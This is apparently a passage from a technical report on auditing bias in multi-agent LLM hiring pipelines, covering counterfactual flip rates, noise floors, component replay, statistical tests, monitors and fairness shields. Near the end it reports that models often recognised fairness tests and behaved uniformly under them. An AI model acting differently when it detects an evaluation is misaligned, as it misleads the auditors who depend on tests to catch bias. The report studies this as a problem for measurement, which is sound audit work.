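In an invented example, a company tests 200 pairs and the decision changes in 12, so the flip rate is 6%. If the man did better in nine of those pairs and the woman in three, the net advantage to men is six decisions, or 3% of pairs. If each sex did better in six, there would be no net advantage, but the flip rate would still be 6%. The absolute score difference also fails to show which sex is favored, because it discards the sign of each difference. A monitor should therefore report the average signed difference too.

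The two measures can disagree because only the flip rate depends on the shortlist threshold. Neither captures a candidate's place in the ranking. In Yashwant and colleagues' example audit of 100 candidates and five jobs, score changes stayed within tolerance for every demographic signal, but measures of rank stability and ranking quality gave borderline results. One borderline result came from the neutral baseline, so demographic signals can't explain all of them.

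With more than two groups, the company can average the flip rate over all pairs or compare each group with a reference group. It could also report the share of matched sets in which the decisions aren't all the same. That share will usually be higher than a pairwise flip rate even without bias, because decisions on six versions have more chances to differ than decisions on two. An agent may also give different answers to identical inputs, so a flip rate means little until the company compares it with the noise floor.

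### An audit of contact-centre scoring

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) applied both measures to software that grades call-centre staff. A language model reads a call transcript, answers questions such as whether the employee greeted the customer, states its confidence and writes coaching notes. These grades can affect pay and promotion.

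The audit covered 18 models and 3,000 real transcripts. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues varied 13 features, including the employee's sex, ethnicity, religion and disability. For ethnicity and religion, they made one set of versions that changed only the name and another that also added short phrases, such as "Inshallah" or a few words of Spanish. Claude 4 Sonnet checked whether each altered transcript kept its meaning, and rejected 20% of the versions for ethnicity and religion. A human check then found 98% of the transcripts with added phrases equivalent to the originals, and at least 99.4% of the others.

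Averaged over all 13 features, flip rates ranged from 5.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 13.0% for Llama 3.2 3B. Most of the features weren't demographic, so these aren't rates of demographic bias. The table gives averages across the models for some individual features.

| What changed | Average flip rate |
|---|---|
| Sex (name and pronouns) | 6.8% |
| Ethnicity, name only | 6.0% |
| Ethnicity, name and phrases | 9.7% |
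| Religion, name only | 6.3% |
| Religion, name and phrases | 9.2% |
| Earlier coaching notes | 16.4% |

An audit that swapped only names would have missed part of the reaction to ethnicity and religion. Coaching notes about earlier performance changed about one answer in six, even though they had no bearing on what happened in the call. This matters for pipelines because an agent's written opinion is what it passes to the next agent at a handoff.

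Accuracy did not reliably indicate fairness. GPT-5-mini on its low setting answered 81.2% of the questions correctly and had a flip rate of 6.3%, while GPT-4o-mini answered 79.5% correctly and had a flip rate of 10.9%. Some of the flips were noise, particularly for DeepSeek-R1, which was almost as inconsistent on identical transcripts as on altered ones.

Basu and Chakraborty found less demographic bias with short written cases in ten fields, including hiring, lending and medicine. Across 11 models, changing names and other demographic details flipped an average of 2.2% of decisions, while trivial edits such as changed punctuation flipped roughly 5%, and changing the prestige of a credential or source flipped 5.8%. Each model judged only about 100 demographic pairs, so 2% is about two flips. The two studies' results may differ because of the tasks as much as the models, since a flip rate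 depends on how many cases are close calls. A company can't assume that either study's flip rate applies to its own pipeline.

### Testing one agent at a time

Rerunning the whole pipeline under a different name measures the bias in the decision that a candidate would actually receive. It doesn't show which agent caused it. For that, the monitor can use component replay: it holds everything else fixed, changes the demographic signal entering one agent, and reruns that agent. Morla and colleagues define the disparity at component c as

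Δ(c) = E[δ(a(g), a(g₀))],

where a(g) is the resulting action for group g, g₀ is the reference group, δ is a flip or a score difference, and E is the average over cases. They haven't yet calculated it for the parts of a pipeline.

To replay the assessor, the monitor retrieves the form the extractor wrote for Emma, changes the name to Daniel and has the assessor score it again. It can then compare the two scores. It can also run the remaining agents to see whether the difference affects the shortlist. In that case it restores Emma's name before the ranker reads anything, because leaving "Daniel" in place would mix the assessor's bias with that of every later agent.

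*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that uses this kind of check to find the causes of failures, such as wrongly issued refunds, rather than to test for bias. The tool holds the earlier steps at their recorded values, changes or resamples one step, and runs the later steps many times. Asking a language model to read the record and identify the step that caused the failure is a poor substitute, with a best accuracy of about 14% on the benchmark Shah cites.

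Randomness complicates replay because rerunning from the extractor can also change what the assessor, ranker and writer produce. Shah points out that a harmless early step can appear to matter simply because rerunning it also reruns the later step that decides the outcome. A bias check can address this by replaying the unaltered version as often as the altered one and comparing the two sets of results.

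Some designs make a biased stage easier to find. Basu and Chakraborty also tried a two-stage system, in which a model extracts features and an ordinary program applies fixed rules to them. The program always gives the same answer for the same features, so any flip must come from the extraction. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, they traced five flips in 300 cases to extracted fields that reflected the slant of the wording. Rewriting the extraction prompt reduced the flips from five to four, too small a change to show that the repair worked.

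Auditors can also use replay inside a single agent. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) replays partial reasoning for both versions of a case to see how the gap between them develops. It found that reasoning resolved some biases but created more.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and assumes that repeated runs give identical results. Emma's application scores 7.1, and the company shortlists everyone who scores at least 7.5. When the monitor changes the name to Daniel throughout the pipeline, the score rises to 7.6. This test detects a half-point gap and a changed decision, but not their source.

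The monitor then changes the name for one agent at a time. When only the extractor receives "Daniel", it writes that the candidate "led" a project instead of "supported" it. The monitor puts "Emma" back on the form, and the assessor gives 7.3. When only the assessor receives "Daniel", it reads the original form and gives 7.2. Changing the name for only the ranker or the writer has no effect.

| Invented scores | Assessor receives "Emma" | Assessor receives "Daniel" |
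|---|---|---|
| Extractor receives "Emma" | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| Extractor receives "Daniel" | 7.3 | 7.6 |

The company now knows that bias enters through both the extractor and the assessor. Alone, the extractor accounts for 0.2 of the 0.5 gap, and the assessor for 0.1. The remaining 0.2 arises because the assessor gives Daniel more credit than Emma for leading a project. The word "led" adds 0.2 to Emma's score and 0.4 to Daniel's.

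Flips add up even less reliably. Neither agent's change alone brings the score to 7.5, so neither causes a flip by itself, but together they cause one. If the threshold were 7.2, either change alone would flip the decision, so the agents' separate flips would add up to two even though only one decision changed. Morla and colleagues observe that a sum of flip rates can even exceed 1, which is impossible for an actual flip rate.

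The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the gap into shares that add up to the whole. It averages each agent's effect over every order in which the monitor could make the changes. The extractor adds 0.2 if its input changes first and 0.4 if it changes second, so its share is 0.3. The assessor adds 0.1 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, so its share is 0.2. Shah's tool estimates such shares by sampling. In a simulated failure that needed two steps to go wrong together, it assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 and gave a third, irrelevant step almost nothing. The total was 0.909, against a true value of 0.91. This confirms that the calculation works in a simulation where the answer is known, though real pipelines are messier.

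Effects can also cancel. If the extractor favoured men by 0.2 and the assessor favoured women by 0.2, the whole-pipeline test might show no bias. The company could then replace the assessor with a fairer model and end up with a biased pipeline. This is a good reason to run both kinds of test.

### What the checks cost

A thorough check of one candidate, with four agents, six groups and three repeats, takes 4 × 6 × 3 = 72 calls, compared with 4 for an ordinary run. Even if the ordinary run counts as one of the repeats, 68 of the calls are extra. Replaying each agent separately and stopping at its own output also takes 72 calls. Running every replay through to the end of the pipeline takes 180, because replaying the extractor means running all four agents, replaying the assessor means running three, and so on. The smallest possible check, with two versions and no repeats, takes 8 calls.

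A company can reduce the cost by checking a random sample. If it gives the 72-call check to 5% of candidates, the average rises from 4 calls per candidate to 7.4. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) describes a way to get more out of such a sample, in work on which of an agent's searches for evidence are useful. Applied to bias, a cheap predictor would first guess the score gap for every candidate. The monitor would then replay a random few and correct the guesses:

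estimate = guess + (R/p) × (measured gap − guess).

Here p is the probability of selecting the candidate for replay, and R is 1 for a selected candidate and 0 otherwise. At p = 0.05, each measured error counts 20 times because it also stands in for the 19 similar candidates that the monitor skipped. The average is right even if the guesses are poor, as long as the predictor stays fixed while the monitor collects the batch. Better guesses make the estimate more precise but don't remove the need for replays. The company can use a sample to estimate how biased its pipeline is, but the check can't protect candidates outside the sample.

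Shadow runs reduce delay but not cost. A copy of the pipeline processes the altered application outside the live path, and its result never reaches a recruiter. Emma's application proceeds at normal speed, so the monitor can report a bias but will often be too late to stop the decision. The copy also needs harmless substitutes for any tools that affect the outside world, or it might send Daniel an interview invitation. Shah's demonstrations use such substitutes, and the tool doesn't cover real tools with side effects.

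None of the software bias audits described here were run on a live system. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues used stored transcripts, and Basu and Chakraborty used written cases. Morla and colleagues used synthetic candidates, as did Yashwant and colleagues. Barach used stored datasets and also describes a live mode that would send a suspect rejection to a person before it became final, but reports no results from it. Only Bertrand and Mullainathan tested decision-makers at work, and those were human employers.

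### Checking only the close calls

A small score gap can change a decision only near the threshold, so a company might check only the candidates who score close to it. Barach's audit provides some evidence for this. It queried the classifier twice for each of 14,653 census records, once with the person's real data and once with sex, race and age set to a privileged baseline. The decision changed in 8.0% of cases.

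Barach then tested how well different signals identified the flips, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen flipped decision above a randomly chosen unflipped one, so guessing gives 0.5. The area was 0.883 for closeness to the threshold, which can be measured without a second query, 0.672 for membership in a disadvantaged group, and 0.963 for the size of the score change.

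Closeness to the threshold is therefore a useful filter, but a narrow one would miss the people whom bias affects most. It would have missed one rejected applicant in the census data, who scored 28.1 but would have scored 66.3 with the protected attributes neutralised. A sensible compromise might be to check everyone near the threshold and a random sample of the rest.

Barach's best-known figures are about saving reviewers' time. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest score changes found 55% of the harmed candidates, meaning people whom the classifier rejected but would otherwise have advanced. Reviewing 5% chosen at random or by group membership found 6%. But measuring the score changes requires both queries for every decision, and the results also show which rejections would have flipped. Those were 0.90% of all decisions, so a reviewer who read only those cases would find every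 harmed candidate by Barach's definition.

That shortcut works because Barach audited a logistic regression, a statistical model that always gives the same score to the same input. An agent built on a language model may give different answers to the same input, in which case a single pair of calls would not show whether the decision changed because of the name or by chance.

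## How does a monitor tell bias from chance?

A language model's answers vary because, for every word, the model calculates how likely each possible next word is, and the software usually picks one partly at random. Emma's application, which scored 7.1, might therefore have scored 7.6 on a second run under the same name.

Chance alone can produce frequent disagreement between runs. Suppose a model shortlists a certain candidate 10% of the time, whatever the name on the application. The probability that two runs give different decisions is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. With six runs, the probability that they are not unanimous is 1 − 0.1⁶ − 0.9⁶, or 47%. An auditor who ran the application once under each of six names would see conflicting decisions almost half the time, even though the name has no effect.

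### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is how much a model's output varies across runs on the same input. To measure it, a monitor runs Emma's unchanged application several times and counts how often the decision changes. If 6% of identical reruns change the decision, a 6% flip rate between Emma and Daniel is not by itself evidence of bias.

Developers can make a model less random by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. Some variation remains even at zero, because computers that process many requests together may round their sums slightly differently each time. When Morla and colleagues set Llama 3.1 8B's temperature to zero, it repeated its score on 97.3% of identical calls. Claude Haiku, whose temperature they couldn't set, repeated its score on only 34.8%.

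The noise floor also depends on the decision. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites measurements of a clinical agent that changed its action in 8.7% of identical reruns. The rate was 2.2% for decisions about intensive care and 17.9% for decisions about caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. A company therefore can't use a noise floor measured on another model or task. According to *Instability Floors* (2026), a flip rate has to be compared with the floor of the same system. In a hiring pipeline, the floor for the shortlist includes the randomness of every agent, so the monitor has to rerun the whole pipeline to measure it.

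The way a prompt signals a person's demographic group can affect results more than chance does. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-5.2 on each of 3,600 prompts. The results varied 5 to 18 times more between different ways of signalling the group than between identical runs.

### Why six names look more biased than two runs

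It is easy to make the wrong comparison even with a measured floor. Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an early draft of AgentFairBench, and their correction is probably the most useful part of the final paper.

The benchmark has 48 short, invented profiles: 24 job candidates, 12 loan applicants and 12 emergency patients. Each profile has six versions, with names that suggest a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The model makes a yes-or-no decision and gives a score, from 0 to 100 for job candidates and from 1 to 5 for loan applicants and patients. Morla and colleagues tested Haiku, Sonnet and Fable from Anthropic, and Llama 3.1 8B. They used up to five prompts, with instructions such as to decide directly, to reason first, or to imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic. Including repeats, they collected 7,909 decisions, each from a single call.

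A cell is one combination of model, domain and prompt. A profile's spread is the highest of its six scores minus the lowest, and this is averaged over each cell. The early draft compared the average spread with the difference between two identical runs and presented the ratio, about 2.4, as a sign of substantial bias.

The gap between the highest and lowest of six numbers tends to be wider than the gap between two, even if all the numbers come from the same source, because an extra number can widen the gap but never narrow it.

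The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Take any point x on the score scale. It lies inside the spread of k scores unless all of them fall below it or all of them fall above it. If F(x) is the probability that a score is at most x, the probability that x lies inside is 1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ. Adding this up along the whole scale gives the expected spread:

E[Rₖ] = ∫ [1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ] dx.

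For noise that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected spread is 1.128σ for two scores and 2.534σ for six, a ratio of 2.25 even without bias. Nearly all of the early draft's 2.4 therefore came from comparing six scores with two. Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. In the example at the start of this section, 47% is 2.6 times 18%.

A monitor should compare the spread over six names with the spread that noise alone would produce over six runs. Dividing by 2.25 would make this adjustment for bell-curve noise, but the right factor depends on the shape of the noise. If every score within some range is equally likely, for example, the factor is 2.14. Morla and colleagues avoid having to choose a factor by building the six-run spread from the variation they observed in repeated calls, scaled to each profile.

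The original comparison put 32 of 40 cells above the noise floor, but the corrected one put only 10 above it. Most of those 10 came from Llama, whose repeated answers varied so little that its floor was close to zero. Dividing by such a small number can make a trivial spread look large. In one hiring cell, the ratio of spread to floor was 17, although the average spread was only 1.23 points out of 100.

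The corrected floor is probably still somewhat too high in 11 cells, nearly all of them Haiku's. In those cells, the spread over six names was reliably smaller than the floor, yet names can add to the noise but shouldn't reduce it. The comparison could therefore miss a modest bias there.

### Shuffling the names

Comparing spreads also does not show whether the same group keeps scoring lowest. If a model gives men one point more than women every time, the spread is tiny, but chance is unlikely to explain it.

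A randomization test can detect this kind of pattern. If names make no difference, every way of matching the names to a candidate's scores is equally likely. The monitor shuffles the names among each candidate's scores, recalculates the gap between the groups' averages, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of arrangements in which the gap is at least as large as the real one. A small p-value means chance would rarely produce such a gap.

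The calculation is easy to do by hand for two groups and a few candidates. Suppose the man's version beats the woman's by one point for each of three candidates. Each pair can stay or swap, which gives 2³ = 8 equally likely arrangements. One sex wins all three pairs in two of them, so p = 2/8 = 0.25, which is weak evidence of bias. With ten candidates and the same one-point gap, p = 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

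In this example, the spread within each pair is one point whichever name goes with which score. Shuffling the names therefore never changes the average spread, so testing it would always give p = 1. Morla and colleagues instead test the gap between the highest and lowest group averages. They shuffle names only within a profile, because the profiles differ in quality far more than the groups differ in score.

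The randomization test covered 34 cells, with 10,000 shuffles each. After a correction for the number of tests, four cells showed a difference, all in hiring: Sonnet and Llama when deciding directly, and Sonnet and Fable when imagining a debate. The spread comparison had flagged none of these four. It had flagged two other Llama cells, but neither showed a consistent pattern in the randomization test.

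The best- and worst-scoring groups were only 1.44 to 2.67 points apart on the 100-point scale. Unexpectedly, White men's names scored lowest in all four cells, whereas the employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's audit had favoured White-sounding names.

This direction is less certain. The test shows that the names affected the scores, but it doesn't show which group the model disfavours. Two Haiku cells narrowly missed significance, and in one of them Black men's names scored lowest, with a gap of 4.54 points, the largest in the study. On the other hand, Morla and colleagues wrote the hiring profiles in two batches of 12, and White men's names came last overall in both, which would happen by chance about once in 36 times. This is only a partial replication, because both batches used the same names and models.

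The model may still be biased in cells without a significant result. If it shifted one group's score by half a standard deviation of its noise, the hiring test would have a 66% chance of detecting the shift. Morla and colleagues recommend using 36 profiles with three repeats, which raises the chance to 97% and requires 36 × 6 × 3 = 648 calls per cell.

### Counting flips in each direction

For yes-or-no decisions on counterfactual pairs, McNemar's test does a similar job with much less computation. It uses only the pairs whose two decisions differ. If the name has no effect, each of these pairs is as likely to favour the man as the woman.

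Suppose a company tests 1,000 pairs. In 40, the agent shortlists the man but not the woman, and in 20 it does the reverse. With b and c for these two counts, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 20)² / 60 = 6.67.

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01, or 0.013 by an exact calculation with 60 coin tosses. The agent probably favours men, although the net effect is only 20 candidates in 1,000.

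The direction of the flips can reveal a bias even when the flip rate is no higher than the noise floor. The flip rate here is 6%. If the noise floor were also 6%, a monitor that compared only those two rates would find nothing, but McNemar's test would still detect that the flips lean towards men. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* warns that an auditor can't attribute a flip rate below the floor to demographics, which is right for the rate on its own.

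McNemar's test assumes the pairs are independent. If the 1,000 pairs came from 100 candidates tested ten times each, a few borderline candidates could produce most of the flips, and the p-value would be too small.

### Testing many attributes

Companies usually accept a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of bias, so a fair agent fails one test in 20. A monitor that runs 20 independent tests, for sex, age, religion and so on, has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

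The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. Morla and colleagues use the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method, which aims to keep false alarms to 5% of all alarms on average. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th of m with a threshold of 0.05 × i/m. It raises an alarm for the largest p-value at or below its threshold and for every smaller one. With 34 tests, the thresholds for the two smallest p-values are 0.0015 and 0.0029.

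The result depends on which tests the auditor counts. Morla and colleagues changed their list of tests after they noticed that some cells appeared twice with overlapping data. Four cells passed with the new list, six would have passed with the original one, and three would have passed under a stricter correction. Their reason for the change was sound and they report all three counts, but a company that could choose the list after seeing the results could often get the result it wanted.

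### Testing again and again

Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If a monitor tests a fresh batch of decisions every month at the 5% level, a fair pipeline has a 46% chance of setting off at least one false alarm within a year. Statisticians call it "peeking" when someone keeps testing until a result turns up.

A monitor can limit false alarms by making each test stricter than the last. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) examines a version that halves the threshold each time, to 0.025 for the first batch, 0.0125 for the second, and so on. The thresholds add up to no more than 0.05, so the overall risk of a false alarm stays within 5%. But by the tenth batch the threshold is about 0.00005, and a bias that appears then is very hard to detect.

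Their own method treats the audit as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the model favours one group. Applied to counterfactual pairs, the gambler's wealth K changes as follows:

Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ × [1 + λₜ (Aₜ(man) − Aₜ(woman))].

A is 1 for a shortlisted candidate and 0 for a rejected one, and λ is the stake, which the gambler must choose before seeing the decisions. With a stake of 0.2, wealth grows by 20% if the model shortlists only the man, shrinks by 20% if it shortlists only the woman, and otherwise stays the same. If the model is fair, no strategy for choosing the stakes makes money on average, and the probability that wealth ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The monitor can therefore check wealth after every decision and raise an alarm at 20 units, with an overall false-alarm risk of at most 5%.

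This freedom makes the test less sensitive. With a constant stake of 0.2, the 60 flips from the McNemar example would leave the gambler with 1.2⁴⁰ × 0.8²⁰, or about 17 units, just short of an alarm. A stake of one third would have left about 30, but nobody knows the best stake in advance, so Chugg and colleagues adjust it using earlier results.

On data about credit defaults, the US census and health insurance, repeated tests without a correction raised far too many false alarms, and tests with the halving correction were usually slower than betting. In one experiment, an unfair model replaced a fair one after 400 steps. Betting kept its false-alarm guarantee and still detected the change sooner than the corrected tests. However, a gap half as large between the groups takes roughly four times as many decisions to detect.

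### Following decisions by group

Counterfactual checks need extra model calls. A monitor can avoid these calls by comparing outcomes across groups in the decisions the pipeline already makes.

Demographic parity, which FairMon tracked earlier in this report, limits the difference between groups' selection rates. If a company shortlists 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, the difference is 0.12. The four-fifths ratio instead divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate, here 0.38/0.50 = 0.76. Under the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The two measures can disagree. Rates of 90% and 78% also differ by 0.12, but their ratio is 0.87, which passes.

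The four-fifths rule does not account for chance. With only 100 men and 100 women, a fair process would produce a gap at least as large as 50% versus 38% about 9% of the time. In AgentFairBench, the ratio fell below 0.8 in one of the 34 cells, which had only 24 profiles. In that cell, Sonnet advanced 50.0% of White men's applications and 64.6% of Black women's.

The groups may also apply for different jobs. Suppose a company accepts 60% of applicants for warehouse jobs and 20% for office jobs, regardless of sex. If 80 of 100 men apply to the warehouse and 80 of 100 women apply to the office, the overall rates are 52% for men and 28% for women. Conditional parity avoids this gap by comparing only people who share some legitimate characteristic, in this case applicants for the same job. Someone has to decide in advance which characteristics are legitimate.

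Equalized odds takes into account whether the decisions were right. If Y = 1 for people who are truly suitable and Y = 0 for those who are not, it requires

|P(A = 1 | G = 1, Y = y) − P(A = 1 | G = 0, Y = y)| ≤ ε

for both values of y. Suitable men and women must have similar chances of selection, and so must unsuitable men and women. Equal opportunity is the half of this requirement that concerns suitable people.

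| Measure | Data needed for each person |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity, four-fifths ratio | Group and decision |
| Conditional parity | Group, decision and the legitimate factor, such as the job |
| Equal opportunity, equalized odds | Group, decision and true outcome |

All of these measures need group labels. A counterfactual check assigns the groups itself, but a group monitor needs each applicant's real sex or ethnicity, which a company may not have or may not want to share. Baumeister and colleagues plan to add privacy protections to FairMon for this reason.

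### Early alarms and late outcomes

If the first man to apply gets an interview and the first woman doesn't, the groups' rates start at 100% and 0%, which could set off a false alarm. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, prevent this by mixing in an initial guess:

estimated rate = (number selected + γκ) / (number of applicants + κ).

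Here γ is the guess and κ is the number of imaginary applicants it counts for. With γ = 0.5 and κ = 24, one rejected woman gives an estimate of 12/25, or 48%, instead of 0%. The guess matters less as real decisions arrive.

In a simulated hiring test with an alarm threshold of 0.1, the monitor raised no alarms when the company accepted 50% of both sexes. When it accepted 50% of men and 20% of women, the alarms began after around 85 time steps and continued. But in 2,000 simulations of university admissions, with 100 applicants each, one choice of settings produced 1,031 alarms even though the admissions algorithm was designed to equalise the acceptance rates of men and women. Unlike the betting method, this one has no guaranteed limit on false alarms, so a company would have to tune the settings on simulations of its own process.

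The monitor runs on RTLola, a language for describing calculations over streams of events. With FairMon, an extension of RTLola, an operator can write demographic parity in one line and choose whether to calculate the rates over the whole history or a recent window. Years of fair decisions can hide a new bias in a long-run average, while a short window shows it sooner but is noisier.

The main difficulty in monitoring equalized odds is the wait for actual outcomes. Baumeister and colleagues replayed records from COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would commit another crime. Its predictions cover two years, so a monitor cannot count a high-risk label as a false positive until two years have passed without a new offence. Once these outcomes began to arrive, the monitor took less than a month to detect that Black defendants had a higher false-positive rate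 than White defendants. Baumeister and colleagues consider the initial delay minor because such tools stay in use for a long time, but it would probably not seem minor to the people assessed during those two years.

Hiring is harder still because a company can eventually learn whether the people it hired did well, but it rarely learns how the rejected candidates would have done. It can monitor demographic parity from the first day, but it may never have the data to monitor equalized odds.

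### When decisions change the groups

Decisions can also change the people they concern. If a bank lends to someone who can't repay, that person's credit score falls, which affects their next application. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, built a monitor that tracks the changing gap in average credit score between two groups.

The monitor uses a "change function" to calculate how each event affects a group's average score, because an ordinary average of past scores would be out of date. For example, if a repaid loan raises one person's score by 1 point in a group of N people, the group's average rises by 1/N. The monitor subtracts these changes from the scores it has seen, averages the results to estimate the group's starting average, and then adds the changes back to estimate the current average. After each event, it reports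 a range that should contain the true gap between groups. One update took about 3 microseconds.

In simulations, giving eligible people in both groups the same chance of a loan led to a less fair distribution of credit scores in the long run than maximising the bank's reward did. An audit of the loan decisions alone would not have shown this. The monitor needs each applicant's group and credit score, the bank's decision, whether the person repaid and, above all, the change function. A bank may know how a default affects a credit score, but an employer is unlikely to know how a rejection affects the next year's applicants.

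The guarantee also applies to each moment separately. At 95% confidence, each range has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, but the chance that at least one of many ranges is wrong can be much higher. A company that raised an alarm the first time the range excluded zero would be peeking, and its chance of a false alarm could be well above 5%.

### Shields that change decisions

A fairness shield sits between the decision-maker and the final decision, and overrules the decision-maker when necessary to keep the groups' outcomes close. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) presents one that guarantees the gap in outcomes will be below a chosen limit after a set number of decisions, such as 100.

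For each applicant, the shield receives the group, the recommended decision and the cost of changing it. It plans backwards from the last decision, after which any tally with too large a gap has an infinite cost. One step earlier, it compares the cost of following the recommendation with the cost of changing it, for every possible tally and applicant. Repeating this back to the first decision gives the lowest-cost plan that always ends within the limit. For demographic parity, the tally needs only four numbers, the applicants and acceptances in each group, and the calculation for 100 decisions took about a second. The plan also requires an estimate of which applicants are likely to come next. A bad estimate raises the cost of the interventions, but the final gap still stays within the limit.

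Cano and colleagues tested shields on four standard datasets, including COMPAS and German credit records. Without a shield, the models broke the demographic parity limit in 44% of cases and the equal opportunity limit in 65%, but with a shield they never broke either. For demographic parity with a limit of 0.1, the loss of accuracy was below 9% on every dataset. For equal opportunity it was often above 10%, and on the German credit data it exceeded 50%. An equal opportunity shield also needs each person's true outcome after the decision, so in hiring it has the same missing data problem as the monitors.

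A shield doesn't distinguish bias from chance. Suppose a fair process accepts each of 50 men and 50 women with 50% probability. The gap in acceptance rates will exceed 0.1 more than a quarter of the time, and the shield will change decisions to prevent it. Cano and colleagues intend this because they want every short run of decisions to be balanced, not just the long-run average. Because the shield also corrects gaps that arise by chance, the 44% doesn't measure how many of the models were biased.

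The shield can also fail a counterfactual check. If the shortlist has too few women near the end of the 100 decisions, the shield may accept Emma but reject Daniel with the same application. The shield reduces the gap between groups by making an individual's result depend on sex, so a company has to decide which kind of fairness it wants before installing one.

*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) makes the interventions less abrupt. Its shield reverses only decisions that would push the running average further from its target, and does so at random, with a probability that rises with the distance from the target. If the probability were three times the squared distance, for instance, the shield would reverse such a decision 3% of the time when a group had 40% of the places and a target of 50%, and 12% of the time when it had 30%. With this gentler approach,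 the shares are highly likely but not certain to stay within the permitted range in the short run, although they do settle at the target in the long run.

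## Which biases do monitors miss or flag wrongly?

A counterfactual check, which changes a detail such as a name and compares the scores, can flag the wrong thing or miss a serious bias. With enough runs, a company can establish that changing a name changes the score, but it may still not know what about the name mattered, and it learns nothing about details it never changed. Reading the agents' written reasoning instead takes less computation, but a biased decision often comes with an ordinary explanation.

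### What a name carries

A name signals social class and familiarity as well as race, and Morla and colleagues point out that no name-based audit can fully separate the three. When they tested the names in their benchmark, models identified the intended race almost perfectly, and the models' impressions of social class followed the same pattern. A score gap between Emily and Lakisha therefore can't be attributed to race alone. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that when a model links a surname with an elite university, only a separate test can show whether that association affects its decisions.

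Auditors can choose names that help separate gender bias from class bias. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) uses first names with no strong class association, such as Carolina and Rodrigo, then adds names that suggest high or low status for each sex. If the gap between men and women is the same at both status levels, class probably doesn't explain it. Separating race from class is likely to be harder, because there may be few names that clearly signal a racial group without also suggesting a class.

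A model may also react to a name because it is unusual. Language software splits rare words into fragments, and 44 of the 60 names in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), an audit of search software, split into two or more. The audit therefore includes control edits that replace Emily with invented words such as "Zephyrox", swap Harvard for Stanford, or change the number "ten". If edits like these move a score as much as a new name does, the company has shown that the agent's scores are unstable, but not yet that they are biased.

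### What the swap leaves in place

If the assessor marks down applicants from a postcode where most residents belong to an ethnic minority, a name-swap check will miss the bias. Both versions of the application have the same postcode, so they lose the same points. The same applies to a school, a gap in employment or a style of English. Barach's census audit, described earlier, showed how much disparity such features can preserve.

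Deleting names doesn't solve this. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites one study in which models made racist decisions from dialect alone. In another study, which used nine open-weight models, the prose of résumés still revealed demographic identity after identifying details were removed. Real résumés probably contain more of these signals than the synthetic ones auditors use, and *Bias in the Tails* (2026) warns that the extra signals could make bias worse in deployed systems.

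A monitor could also change the proxies, giving Daniel a different school and postcode. But the school might matter for the job, in which case the two versions would no longer describe equally qualified people. Changing more details also raises the risk of an implausible case. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, the software generated a loan application from a Hindu named Miguel Garcia. Such a person could exist, but a model might react to the unusual combination rather than to the religion.

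The check also covers only the attributes on its list. AgentFairBench's profiles don't include ages, and its names signal only race and sex, so an agent could pass the benchmark and still reject everyone over 50.

### When the model recognises the test

A ranker is particularly hard to test because it sees several candidates at once. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests based on AgentFairBench's profiles. The models rated candidates one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked candidates in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a difference after correction for multiple testing.

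When all four candidates had the same profile and differed only in the race their names suggested, the models ranked them as equal every time. The models also tied every group whose members differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked an open question about the purpose of such requests, they said it was a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The ties therefore don't show whether the models would rank real candidates impartially. Vohra and Ravikiran also hid the comparison by mixing in profiles of varying quality. The models then never tied a whole group, and they volunteered that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time. A company testing its ranker needs this second design.

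The order in which candidates were listed affected their rankings about as much as any demographic trait did. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places on average. This was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the same rankings, although the data weren't sufficient to establish that the order effect was larger. A monitor that always listed Emma before Daniel could wrongly report an effect of order as a preference for women.

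Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake. After they reworded the instructions, applications with Black-sounding names appeared to score 0.32 lower. But those names had by chance appeared on weaker applications, and the gap shrank to 0.01 once they used the same applications for both groups.

### Justified differences and shared mistakes

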